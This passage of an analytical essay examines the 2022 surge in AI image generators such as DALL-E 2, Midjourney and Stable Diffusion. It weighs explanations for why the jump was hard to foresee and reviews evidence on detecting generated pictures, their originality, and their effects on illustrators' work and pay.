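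It was also easy to show the results to others. On Midjourney's server, prompts and pictures appeared in public channels, so newcomers could see and copy what other people had typed. Before the July opening, each paying subscriber could invite five friends. Discord credits public sharing with much of Midjourney's growth. Discord was promoting a business partner, but the explanation is plausible, because every picture both advertised the tool and helped people learn to use it. Craiyon spread through jokes. Dayma told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that he followed a Twitter account that collected the oddest results, such as trail-camera footage of teddy bears. A blurry picture can still be funny, which helps explain why Craiyon's low quality did not hold it back.

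Open weights also spread the technology by letting other companies build products on it. Prisma Labs based its avatar feature on Stable Diffusion instead of training its own image generator, and had a hit within about three months of the model's public release. One insider told NPR that a pack of avatars cost the company about 50 cents to process. Hobbyists had adapted Google's DreamBooth method to Stable Diffusion about two weeks after the release. By 13 December, AI photo editors held three of the top four places in the American App Store, according to PetaPixel, although not all of them necessarily used Stable Diffusion. Kreminski thought that dozens of start-ups were building on the model.

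Most companies that wanted to build on DALL-E 2 had to wait until OpenAI opened it to developers on 3 November. Microsoft and the photo company Mixtiles were among the few with early access. When VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had dropped its waitlist, it also mentioned the arrival of more accessible rivals, while OpenAI credited better safety filters. These may both have contributed, but the waitlist ended five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, which makes it hard to believe that competition played no part.

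### Who used the tools, and for what

The best evidence about ordinary use is the prompts people typed. Xie and colleagues analysed 145,074 prompts that 1,665 people typed on Midjourney's server between 20 June and 17 July 2022, and about 2.2 million Stable Diffusion prompts from 10,380 people.

A small group typed most of the prompts. The median Midjourney user typed 12 prompts in the four weeks, while the average was 87 and one person typed 2,493, or 89 a day. The less active half of users therefore typed at most 7% of all the prompts. For Stable Diffusion, the median was 62 and the average 213, and the less active half typed at most 15%. If DALL-E 2's users were similar, the typical one made far fewer than 1.3 pictures a day.

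People asked for portraits and paintings more than anything else, and each of those words appeared in about 19% of the Stable Diffusion prompts. Of the 50 most common terms, 25 described how the picture should look, such as "detailed" or "cinematic", and only nine described what should be in it. Prominent names included Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Joe Biden, along with *Star Wars* and *Blade Runner*. Xie and colleagues found pairs such as "movie poster", "comic book" and "fashion model", and took them as signs of possible uses in design. That is weak evidence, because someone who types "movie poster" may only want an image in that style.

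The logs identify users by number, so they do not show how many were professionals. They also over-represent enthusiasts. Most of the Midjourney prompts date from before the open beta, when users needed an invitation. OpenAI said its users included artists, creative directors, authors and architects, some of whom planned to illustrate children's books or make storyboards for films, but it gave no proportions. About 100,000 of its 1.5 million users had joined its Discord community by September. The logs and OpenAI's examples are consistent with a large casual public and a much smaller group who used the tools for work.

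### Compared with Prisma and ChatGPT

Prisma Labs had done something similar before. Its first app, Prisma, came out for the iPhone on 11 June 2016 and used AI to make phone photographs look like famous paintings. According to The Moscow Times, the founder said people had downloaded it more than 1.6 million times in under two weeks. VentureBeat put the total at over 10 million after about six weeks, before there was an Android version. After four months, a spokesperson claimed 70 million downloads (VentureBeat gives 43 million on Android and 27 million on iPhones).

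Prisma, an AI picture app, spread faster in 2016 than DALL-E 2 did in 2022. DALL-E 2 had about 3 million users seven months after its launch, although OpenAI limited access for most of that time, and downloading an app takes less effort than making a picture from scratch. The size of the audience in 2022 was therefore less new than the pictures were. Anyone who remembered Prisma had good reason to expect that millions of people would try a cheap, easy image generator once a good one existed.

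OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a waitlist. Sam Altman announced on 5 December that it had passed a million users, a number DALL-E 2 had taken about five months to reach. Lensa, which peaked in the same weeks, grew faster at first, with 12.6 million downloads in eleven days. But its downloads fell by 93% from December to January, while analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Midjourney kept its users better than Lensa did, and its products had over 20 million users by August 2025, according to TIME (2025).

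### Had the developers expected it?

Dayma told Al-Sibai that he was surprised at how fast Craiyon grew, and that he had to put his next model on hold to deal with the overloaded server. In BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini*, he said that he made the program more efficient, but traffic then rose again. He said this while it was happening, so hindsight is unlikely to have distorted his account much.

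Midjourney's growth was also "bigger and faster than they could've ever imagined", according to Discord, though it said so in a later promotional article. Discord's lack of preparation is better evidence that the growth was unexpected. Midjourney soon reached Discord's limit of about a million members per server, and ByteByteGo's *How Discord Serves 15-Million Users on One Server* reports that Discord's staff first mistook the traffic for a bot attack. That summer Holz said that if ten million people wanted to use a tool like his, "there actually aren't enough computers". By January the server had 9.5 million members, though most were not making pictures at any given moment.

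OpenAI's expectations are harder to infer. In May it planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week, a rate at which admitting a million would have taken 19 years. Two months later it announced that it would invite a million within weeks. OpenAI had said from the start that it was going slowly for safety reasons, and it already had a long waitlist, so the slow start reflects caution and is weak evidence of how many users it expected.

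## Why was the jump hard to anticipate?

There are at least six possible explanations for why so few people saw the jump coming, and each has to fit two facts. The largest measured improvement came with OpenAI's GLIDE in December 2021, but most people noticed nothing until DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022. Some of the explanations account for why the technical change was sudden, some for why people were slow to notice it, and some for neither.

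### A misleading score

FID, the standard automatic score, misled people mainly by ranking the wrong systems first. At the end of 2021 two GANs, LAFITE and XMC-GAN, had better published scores than GLIDE. FID may also have led people to expect slow progress to continue, by improving smoothly while the pictures changed sharply. This is only a partial explanation, because on OpenAI's figures FID also improved sharply from DALL-E to GLIDE.

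Google's tests of its generator Parti in June 2022 show how misleading FID rankings could be. Parti's FID was only about two points better than XMC-GAN's, 7.23 against 9.33 (lower is better). But when five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of pictures, the majority found Parti's more realistic 91.7% of the time. On captions about four times as long, XMC-GAN had the better FID, 14.12 against 15.97, although its pictures looked much worse to Google's researchers. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* calls this "a cautionary tale" for anyone who compares generators by FID alone.

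The Parti paper also included a baseline that, for each COCO caption, searched about four billion training images and returned the closest match instead of generating a picture. These real pictures got an FID of 17.97, worse than GLIDE's 12.24. People found them more realistic than Parti's pictures, though only by 54.8% to 45.2%. FID on this benchmark mostly measures how closely a set of pictures resembles COCO as a whole, so real pictures can score worse than generated ones.

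Later studies confirmed that FID could misrank image generators. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) collected 207,000 judgements of realism from more than 1,000 paid participants. Diffusion models clearly did best on every dataset except one, where they tied with other types, yet GANs often had better FID scores. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) compared people's votes between generators with votes assigned to whichever generator had the better FID on COCO. The correlation was −0.900, so FID ranked the generators almost in reverse.

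FID was therefore a poor measure of diffusion models' quality, but it is less clear that this caused the surprise. Hardly any artists or journalists would have looked up FID scores, and specialists had better evidence because the GLIDE paper also reported preference tests.

### One late addition

In his October 2022 essay, Alex Irpan wrote that diffusion had been gaining momentum and that classifier-free guidance was the key to the improved pictures. On this view, the leap combined parts that already existed separately, but one of them was still missing in 2020, so a forecaster then could not have known how well they would work together.

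Nichol and colleagues, who developed GLIDE, similarly wrote in December 2021 that some networks could already make photorealistic pictures, though not from captions, while text-to-image systems could handle free-form prompts but not produce photorealistic pictures that fully matched them. They set out to combine the two abilities. Aditya Ramesh said in VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact* that the first DALL-E also combined two things, a transformer like GPT and a DeepMind technique for breaking pictures into tokens.

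A GAN's user could get better but less varied pictures by narrowing the range of random inputs. According to Ho and Salimans, the obvious equivalents for diffusion models only made the pictures blurry, and nobody knew how to avoid this until classifier guidance appeared in May 2021. Classifier-free guidance followed within months.

Dieleman (2022) noted in *Guidance* that OpenAI used classifier-free guidance in GLIDE so soon after the idea was published that people sometimes credit OpenAI with it. OpenAI added it after GLIDE's main training by training the model a little longer with 20% of the captions blanked out. A short extra step like this is hard to forecast because it can't be inferred from the training budget or the size of the network.

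Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, called guidance "probably the main driver" of the previous six months' results and "a real step change". His follow-up post, *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (2023), compares the improvement to giving a model ten times as many weights. These are an expert's impressions, and Irpan's essay recommends Dieleman's post, so their views are not independent.

OpenAI's tests allow a rough check. People preferred GLIDE to DALL-E 87% of the time for realism, or odds of 6.7 to 1. They preferred guided GLIDE to unguided GLIDE about 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If preferences are consistent across the two tests, unguided GLIDE would have beaten DALL-E at odds of

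6.7 / 2.7 ≈ 2.5 to 1

which is about 71% of the time. For matching the caption, the same calculation gives 2.2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.64 to 1, or 39%. So without guidance GLIDE would still have looked more realistic than DALL-E, but it would probably have followed captions less well. This supports Irpan's account, though it also leaves a good part of the gain in realism to diffusion itself.

Dieleman conceded that guidance was "far from the only reason" that diffusion worked so well on images. The usual training method also gives less weight to fine detail that people barely notice. Parti, which uses guidance but not diffusion, matched Imagen's FID.

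Nobody in 2020 could have described the systems of 2022 in detail, because guidance had not yet been developed. But the method and OpenAI's results with it had been public since December 2021, so guidance alone cannot explain the surprise of April 2022.

### The best models were private

If outsiders were surprised because they knew only old or weakened models, people inside the companies should have been surprised earlier. According to Ramesh, OpenAI's researchers were. But he was surprised again by how quickly DALL-E 2 became useful to the public, so seeing the pictures early had not let him predict how others would react.

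Nichol and colleagues kept the full GLIDE model private because, they wrote, it could make disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They released only a smaller model trained on filtered data, which did worse than the hobbyists' notebooks in Crowson's small test.

The companies did publish pictures, but outsiders could not tell how carefully they had selected them. The Parti paper was unusually open about this, describing a process it called "growing the cherry tree", in which someone tries a prompt, studies the results, rewords the prompt and repeats this until it produces something outstanding. Many of the paper's showpieces came from such sessions. It was therefore reasonable for a sceptic to discount the companies' sample pages, though a sceptic who always did so would also have discounted GLIDE.

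Although the companies withheld their models, they published their findings. The public GLIDE paper included grids of random samples and the results of its preference tests. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why hobbyists and the public were surprised, but a poor one for why specialists were.

### A threshold of usefulness

Steady improvement can look like a jump if a tool is useless until it reaches a certain quality. Google's Parti is the best 2022 system for testing this, because Google trained it in four sizes on the same data.

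| Weights | FID on COCO | Fall in FID per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 13% |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4% |

The last column, calculated from Google's scores, shows sharply diminishing returns. Anyone who saw only these scores might have stopped at 3 billion weights. But on a varied set of 1,600 prompts, people preferred the 20-billion model's pictures to the 3-billion model's 56.8% of the time for realism and 62.7% for matching the prompt. The gain in matching was especially large for prompts that asked for writing in the picture, but there was none for fruit, vegetables and plants.

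In Google's examples, some abilities appeared only at the largest size. Asked for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean, convincing car that never existed, apparently a mix of several 1960s sports cars, while the 20-billion-parameter model drew the right car. The largest model also wrote "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a road sign. Google chose the prompts, though it did not hand-pick the pictures, and a handful of examples cannot show exactly at what size an ability begins.

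Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, explain how gradual improvement can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a prompt needs three skills, such as drawing the right object, in the right colour, in the right place. If a generator manages each half the time, and successes are independent, it gets all three right with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

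or one picture in eight. If each skill improves to 0.9, the result is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, or nearly three in four. Each skill has become less than twice as reliable, but the whole picture is almost six times as likely to be right.

They tested the idea on small diffusion models that drew a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations, and none showed a small blue triangle. By its fourth pass through the data, the network had learned rough shapes and sizes but still drew mostly in red, the most common colour. At about the 20th pass it began to use blue for combinations close to those it had seen, and at about the 40th it quite suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. The average of its scores for shape, colour and size rose fairly smoothly, but the product of the three scores jumped.

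They also gave a formula for the chance of having learned all of n skills after t steps, if the network has a chance p of learning each skill at every step:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a network has a 0.1 chance of learning each missing skill at each step, it is more likely than not to have a single skill after 7 steps, three skills after 15, and ten skills after 26. Ten skills take less than four times as long as one, so a network that has mastered the basics can soon handle long combinations.

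Okawa and colleagues warned against applying these results directly to large models, and compared their experiments to research on mice. They also measured how ability changed during training, not with model size. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities, the pattern held only in part, because one combination came earlier than expected. However, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports the same sharp turn at every strength of guidance, and finds that guidance helps with new combinations only after the network has learned to combine the parts.

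Researchers disagree about whether similar jumps in language models are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Okawa and colleagues accept similar arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion, calling the smooth average deceptive. A user who asks for a small blue triangle needs the size, colour and shape to be right in the same image.

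A smoothly improving score can hide the absence of an ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with the Brier score, a measure of error on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first gets 1.5, and one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few tasks, including translation from French to English, show sharp jumps even when the scoring gives partial credit.

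This dispute matters less to a forecaster than whether anyone is tracking how often generators get each part of a picture right. Someone who knew those rates for objects, colours and positions could have multiplied them to predict when whole pictures would become reliable, but FID doesn't measure them.

But the threshold account fits the dates poorly. The largest step, from DALL-E to GLIDE, came from a change of method, not from greater scale. And DALL-E 2 amazed the public before composition had crossed any threshold, since it still got most simple relations wrong.

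DALL-E 2 had crossed a lower threshold, at which a user who could choose among several attempts would usually find one worth keeping. *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2*, a May 2022 post, says that nothing else could produce so many great results so quickly, "not even by hiring an artist", but that DALL-E 2 gave too little control for much professional design and illustration. A tool can thus become useful for playing with ideas years before it is useful for finished work, so a forecast of when a tool will be useful needs to specify the use.

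### Hard for people, hard for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers found it fairly easy to play draughts or do well in intelligence tests, but very hard to see and move as well as a one-year-old child, which became known as Moravec's paradox. People who expected art to come last mistakenly assumed, contrary to the paradox, that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. If this explanation is right, they would have ranked tasks by the talent or training a person needs.

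The 2016 survey of AI researchers fits this fairly well. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry decades before proving publishable theorems. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compared the forecasts with what happened and found that progress was slower than expected in robotics and faster in language and programming. Progress in game-playing was also slower than expected, which does not fit, since games are a standard example of something hard for people and easy for machines.

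Frey and Osborne followed Moravec in counting the handling of irregular objects as a bottleneck to automation, but they counted creative work as one too.

Moravec's paradox would not have given a clear forecast for pictures in 2010 anyway. Drawing well is hard for people, which suggests that it should be easy for machines, but it also depends on seeing well, which is easy for people and so should be hard for machines.

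Irpan's essay offers a better rule, that AI advances fastest in fields where the most human work is freely available. People had put enormous amounts of writing, photographs and art online, so language and pictures advanced quickly, while few other fields had anything comparable. He added that quantity alone is not enough. If it were, programs that learn by playing Atari games would be far more powerful by now, because they can generate unlimited experience. By this rule, AI should master pictures well before housework. However, he published it six months after DALL-E 2, and it doesn't predict when advances will happen.

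This explanation is also the hardest to test, since most of the evidence that people expected art to come last is recollections and general remarks. It may explain why the order of events seemed wrong to people, but it does little to explain why the change came in 2022 rather than 2025.

### Nobody had asked

Before April 2022, few people had asked when a machine would draw convincing pictures from captions in a way that let the answers be checked later. The 2016 survey and the State of AI Report's October 2021 predictions both left it out. If this was the reason for the surprise, people should have forecast more accurately on subjects where somebody did ask.

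Language models provide that comparison. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on two tests for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
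| MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the test, reported that scores were rising only slowly with model size and that large gains would probably require better methods. Someone might have reasoned similarly about image generation from Parti's flattening FID.

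The forecasting contest's clear questions did not prevent the surprise, but they did help with the next forecast. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his predicted range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters of image generation had no such contest to learn from.

Someone could easily have written a scorable forecasting question in mid-2021, such as how often people would choose the best generator's picture over a real COCO photograph a year later. Google reported a rate of just over 39% the following May. Forecasters might have guessed far too low, as they did for mathematics, but we would now know by how much. The surprise over pictures is much harder to measure than the surprise over language models because there was no such question. The lack of a question does less to explain why people were surprised.

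### Weighing the explanations

Guidance is the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI tested it while keeping the data and computing power roughly the same. Secrecy comes next. The facts are undisputed and explain the gap between December and April, but only for people who did not read the papers. The flaws of FID are just as well documented, but there is little sign that anyone based a forecast on it. The arithmetic behind the threshold explanation is sound, but the evidence from real image generators is thin and comes mostly from Parti. The question was indeed missing, but the contest on language models suggests that asking it would not have helped much the first time. The reversal of Moravec's paradox has the weakest support, although it probably describes how many people outside the field felt.

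A careful observer could have anticipated part of the jump. By the end of May 2021, OpenAI had published results in which diffusion models beat GANs, and DALL-E had shown that a network could handle free-form prompts. An outsider could have guessed that somebody would combine the two, as GLIDE's developers did for these reasons. The GLIDE paper came out on 20 December 2021. Anyone who relied on its preference tests, rather than its FID table or the small public model, could have known more than three months before DALL-E 2 that pictures about as realistic were possible.

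Tracking separate skills might have helped people anticipate progress on the faults that remained. After Google published Imagen in May 2022, one commenter on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* argued that DALL-E 2's problems were not deep and needed no new paradigm, only larger versions of much the same parts. The commenter had noticed that the main change was a larger text encoder, and that Imagen handled spelling and relations better. Comparing the two systems to find what differed was a good way to reason, but it could not show how soon the faults would be fixed. Simple errors of relation and colour took about three more years to mostly disappear.

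## Which of the earlier predictions failed, and which held?

People who expected machines to take up art last usually believed that a computer could not make pictures that passed for human work, that it could not be creative, or that creative jobs were safe. These claims can fail separately. A generator's pictures could pass for human work without being original, and clients who cared more about price could choose it over illustrators even if its pictures were obviously machine-made.

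### Pictures that pass for human work

The claim that machines can never make a convincing picture had, in a narrow sense, failed long before 2022, since a single example is enough to refute it. Most visitors to AARON's exhibitions in the 1970s assumed that a human artist had made the drawings. It was still unclear whether a machine could make convincing pictures to order, for almost any subject. Google partly answered this in May 2022, when it tested Imagen's pictures against real photographs and people picked out the photograph only 60.5% of the time.

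Others have since run similar tests. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 test by Pocol and colleagues, which used pictures of people. Scott Alexander, the blogger who bet on composition, tested his readers on paintings and digital art and published the results on Astral Codex Ten in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024). *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) and Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) both used photographs.

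Suppose people recognise a fraction k of the pictures and guess at the rest. Their accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2a − 1. The last column of the table gives k for each test.

| Test | Set-up | Correct | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | Imagen's picture beside a real photograph | 60.5% | 21% |
| Pocol and colleagues, 2023 | Pictures of people | 61% | 22% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2024 | 50 artworks, about 11,000 people | 60% | 20% |
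| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Generated and real photographs | about 75% | 50% |
| Pavão, 2025 | 20 pictures each from 120 hard cases, 165 people | 54% | 8% |

Both the highest and the lowest scores date from 2025, so the choice of pictures evidently matters more than the year. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases. In the other 2025 study, accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32% to 99%, so about two-thirds of viewers took the hardest one for a photograph. Viewers also mistook photographs for generated pictures, and only 28% judged one real photograph correctly. Pocol and colleagues had expected people to score 85%, so in 2023 even researchers who studied the question overestimated how well people could tell generated pictures from photographs.

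Alexander's test is the most informative about art, but he deliberately made it hard. He left out generated pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the glossy style that people associate with DALL-E. He also avoided human-made pictures with complicated poses, which would have given the answer away. The test therefore measures how well people detect what he called "subtle differences in style and quality", not how often they are fooled online.

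A typical score of 30 out of 50 is weak evidence of one person's ability, since someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in ten. The average across 11,000 people does show a real but small ability. *AI Art Turing Test*, a later version of the quiz by another programmer, points out that Alexander left skipped pictures out of the scores, so people could raise theirs by skipping the hard ones. The true average may be a little lower.

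People scored poorly partly because they judged by style. Given an even mix of human and AI pictures, readers would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century ones human but only 31% of the digital ones. They took every AI-generated Impressionist picture for human work, and the only human one, a village scene by Gauguin, for AI. About 60% attributed a famous painting by Ingres to AI, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like garbled English. Readers' two favorite pictures were both AI-generated, as were the two favorites of the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art.

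Some people could tell generated pictures from real ones. Professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which someone guessing would do about once in 22 trillion attempts. One of Alexander's friends, a digital artist, spotted a generated picture of a ruined gateway. She said that in real pictures "the details have logic to them", but the gateway's ornaments did not resemble anything, even a worn-down version of something.

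In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner replied to Alexander that experts once accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer, which now look plainly inferior. On this view, whether an image fools people depends partly on what they have learned to notice, and they may learn to notice more. There is little sign of this so far. Pavão's participants barely improved with repeated attempts, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large multi-country study in which people often did no better than chance at recognising synthetic images, audio and text.

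The first claim proved false in 2022. Imagen's pictures often passed for photographs, and a Midjourney picture won the Colorado prize from judges who did not know it was generated. An attentive artist can still often spot a generated picture when most people can't, so a weaker claim holds.

### Originality and Duchamp's urinal

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named creative work as a barrier to automation. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they wrote that they had "firmly believed" creative tasks would remain a safe haven for human workers, barring major unforeseen leaps. They now granted that DALL-E 2 could mirror the work of designers and advertising executives, but argued that it does so by recombining existing work.

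The first part of their argument is about data. They wrote that a mixture of Mozart and Schubert will not produce music like Arvo Pärt's, and that a mixture of Impressionist paintings will not produce conceptual art. Their main example is *Fountain*, the porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp bought from a plumbing supplier and presented as sculpture. Duchamp knew urinals from the real world, and no collection of Impressionist paintings could have taught him to present one as art.

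This comparison is unfair to the generators because Stable Diffusion learned from a selection of billions of captioned pictures from the web, which presumably included urinals, plumbing catalogues and photographs of *Fountain*. A model trained only on pictures from before 1917 would be a fairer test, but Frey and Osborne had no such experiment to cite.

The second part of their argument is stronger. They asked what prompt Duchamp would have given a machine, even one that had seen everything he had, since anyone who types "a urinal exhibited as a sculpture" has already had the idea. AI does best when somebody can define the goal, such as a high score in a game, and nobody can define the goal of making something entirely new. They concluded that generators would be better at sequels than at original stories, and that much of the creativity lies in writing the prompt and choosing the result.

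But *Fountain* is a very high standard, and few human illustrators would meet it. Duchamp changed what people counted as art, which is the rarest of Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Another of her kinds is combining familiar ideas. Alexander used *Fountain* to make the opposite point, joking that if art is most meaningful when it challenges our idea of art, Sam Altman is the greatest artist of the century. He also wrote that he had never seen a human make "this exact type of weird bird", which appeared in a generated picture in his quiz. That is a kind of novelty, though a much smaller one than changing what counts as art.

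Researchers have tried to measure how the tools affect novelty. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than four million works by over 50,000 people on a large art-sharing site, about 5,800 of whom were known to have adopted image generators. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the adopters' averages before and after they adopted the tools, and B₁ and B₂ are the non-adopters' averages over the same periods. If adopters go from 10 pictures a month to 15 while non-adopters go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 4 pictures a month. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tools.

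Adopters posted about seven extra works in the first month and 15 in the second, then settled above their starting level. By the sixth month, about 3% of views of their work led to a "favourite", up from 2%. To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee represented each picture's subject matter and visual style as separate vectors and calculated how much the direction of each vector differed from those of other pictures.

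The adopters' subjects became more alike on average, but their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Visual style became more uniform both on average and at the extreme. Zhou and Lee warned that creative fields could fill up with generic work. Their results held when they checked whether a burst of enthusiasm might have led artists both to try AI and to post more.

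In a follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tracked 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 to test whether those using AI had found more ideas that nobody had tried before. They treated the subject of each picture as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They counted a picture at a corner of the boundary as new to history, though strictly it was new only to the sample.

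After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, AI users produced many more of these corner pictures than matched artists who did not use AI, but a smaller share of the AI users' pictures reached the corners. As a hypothetical example, an artist who makes 10 pictures a month, of which one in 100 reaches a corner, makes a corner picture every ten months. If AI raises output to 20 pictures a month but cuts the rate to one in 150, the artist makes one every seven and a half months. Zhou and colleagues found no gain beyond the extra volume, so AI did not seem to make each attempt more inventive.

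Volume did help more people contribute. The most productive tenth of AI users made nearly 35% of the corner pictures before the generators arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among the other artists, the top tenth made more than 30% throughout.

Writing shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative than those written without help, but they were also more similar to one another.

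The measurements fit Frey and Osborne's account fairly well, since people with generators mostly made more variations on existing subjects. They do not show that a generator can be original by itself, because a person wrote the prompts and chose what to post. The claim that machines cannot be creative is false if creativity includes combining familiar things in new ways, as it did for Boden, and was arguably already false in 2004, but it still stands if only work like Duchamp's counts. I would call the claim weakened, because what remains of it is much narrower than what Frey and Osborne believed in 2013.

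### Illustrators' work and pay

If only breakthroughs are out of reach for AI, most creative jobs have lost their protection from automation, because few clients pay illustrators for breakthroughs. Frey and Osborne expected novices to undercut skilled illustrators and writers, but they did not expect the jobs to vanish. They compared generative AI with Uber. Satellite navigation meant that drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets, so more people drove, and Frey's group found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber entered a city.

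The best early test comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) applies difference-in-differences to the records of 80,993 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After the image generators appeared, people selling design, image and art services got 2.1% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields, and earned 5.2% less. That works out to a fall of about 3% in pay per job, which fits the Uber comparison. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

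These estimates are probably too low. Hui and colleagues dated the change to April 2022, when hardly any clients could use DALL-E 2, so some of their "after" months came too early to show much. Their data also included only profiles still active in April 2023, so it left out anyone who had given up. They added in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the decline was still growing after six to eight months, and that the freelancers with the best records lost more than others.

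According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, a study of job advertisements found a much larger drop. Postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to other work after the generators came out. The two results are compatible because postings measure client demand, while Hui and colleagues measured the work of freelancers who stayed.

Artists also changed how much they published and what they drew. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, estimated that digital artists on DeviantArt posted 21% fewer works than craft artists after the site added its own generator in November 2022. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that people who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others. They also drew a wider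 range of subjects and avoided the tags common on generated pictures. Neither study measured income, but both suggest that the generators discouraged illustrators, even where no client was involved.

Surveys of working artists report much heavier losses. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by the British Association of Illustrators, 46% said they had lost work to AI, up from 32% in 2025. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) summarises the findings, and Báo Mới's *Ngày càng nhiều họa sĩ minh họa mất việc vì AI*, a Vietnamese news report, gives more detail. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year. Among those who could estimate their losses from AI, nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. About 36% said clients had asked them to copy, refine or redraw generated pictures, so AI had also changed some of the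 work that remained.

People who have lost work have more reason to answer such voluntary surveys. The Association of Illustrators' invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opened by mentioning reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of artists' work. The problem is easier to quantify for photographers. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members replied in 2026. If 58% of those had lost commissions and no other member had, the share among all members would be about 12%.

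In a Japanese survey of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers, about 12% reported losing income to generative AI, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The survey asked about lost income, not lost commissions. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional artists, who reported fewer job opportunities and more stress.

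In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, 66% of the creative professionals surveyed said that using AI had raised their earnings. The survey was part of a project comparing AI models, which probably attracted people who liked the tools, just as the illustrators' survey probably attracted people the tools had hurt.

Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, avoided this problem by using American government data on pay and employment. He compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. The more exposed occupations showed no clear fall in earnings, their hours rose, and the results for employment were mixed. Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields* reports that the data ran from 2017 to 2024 and that some exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023. This is good evidence against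 a general collapse in artists' pay, but weaker evidence about illustrators, because Makridis measured exposure to language models rather than image generators.

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, finds that American creative industries as a whole lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, a decline previously seen only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. He thinks it is extremely difficult to prove how many of these losses AI caused, partly because media companies are reluctant to admit using it.

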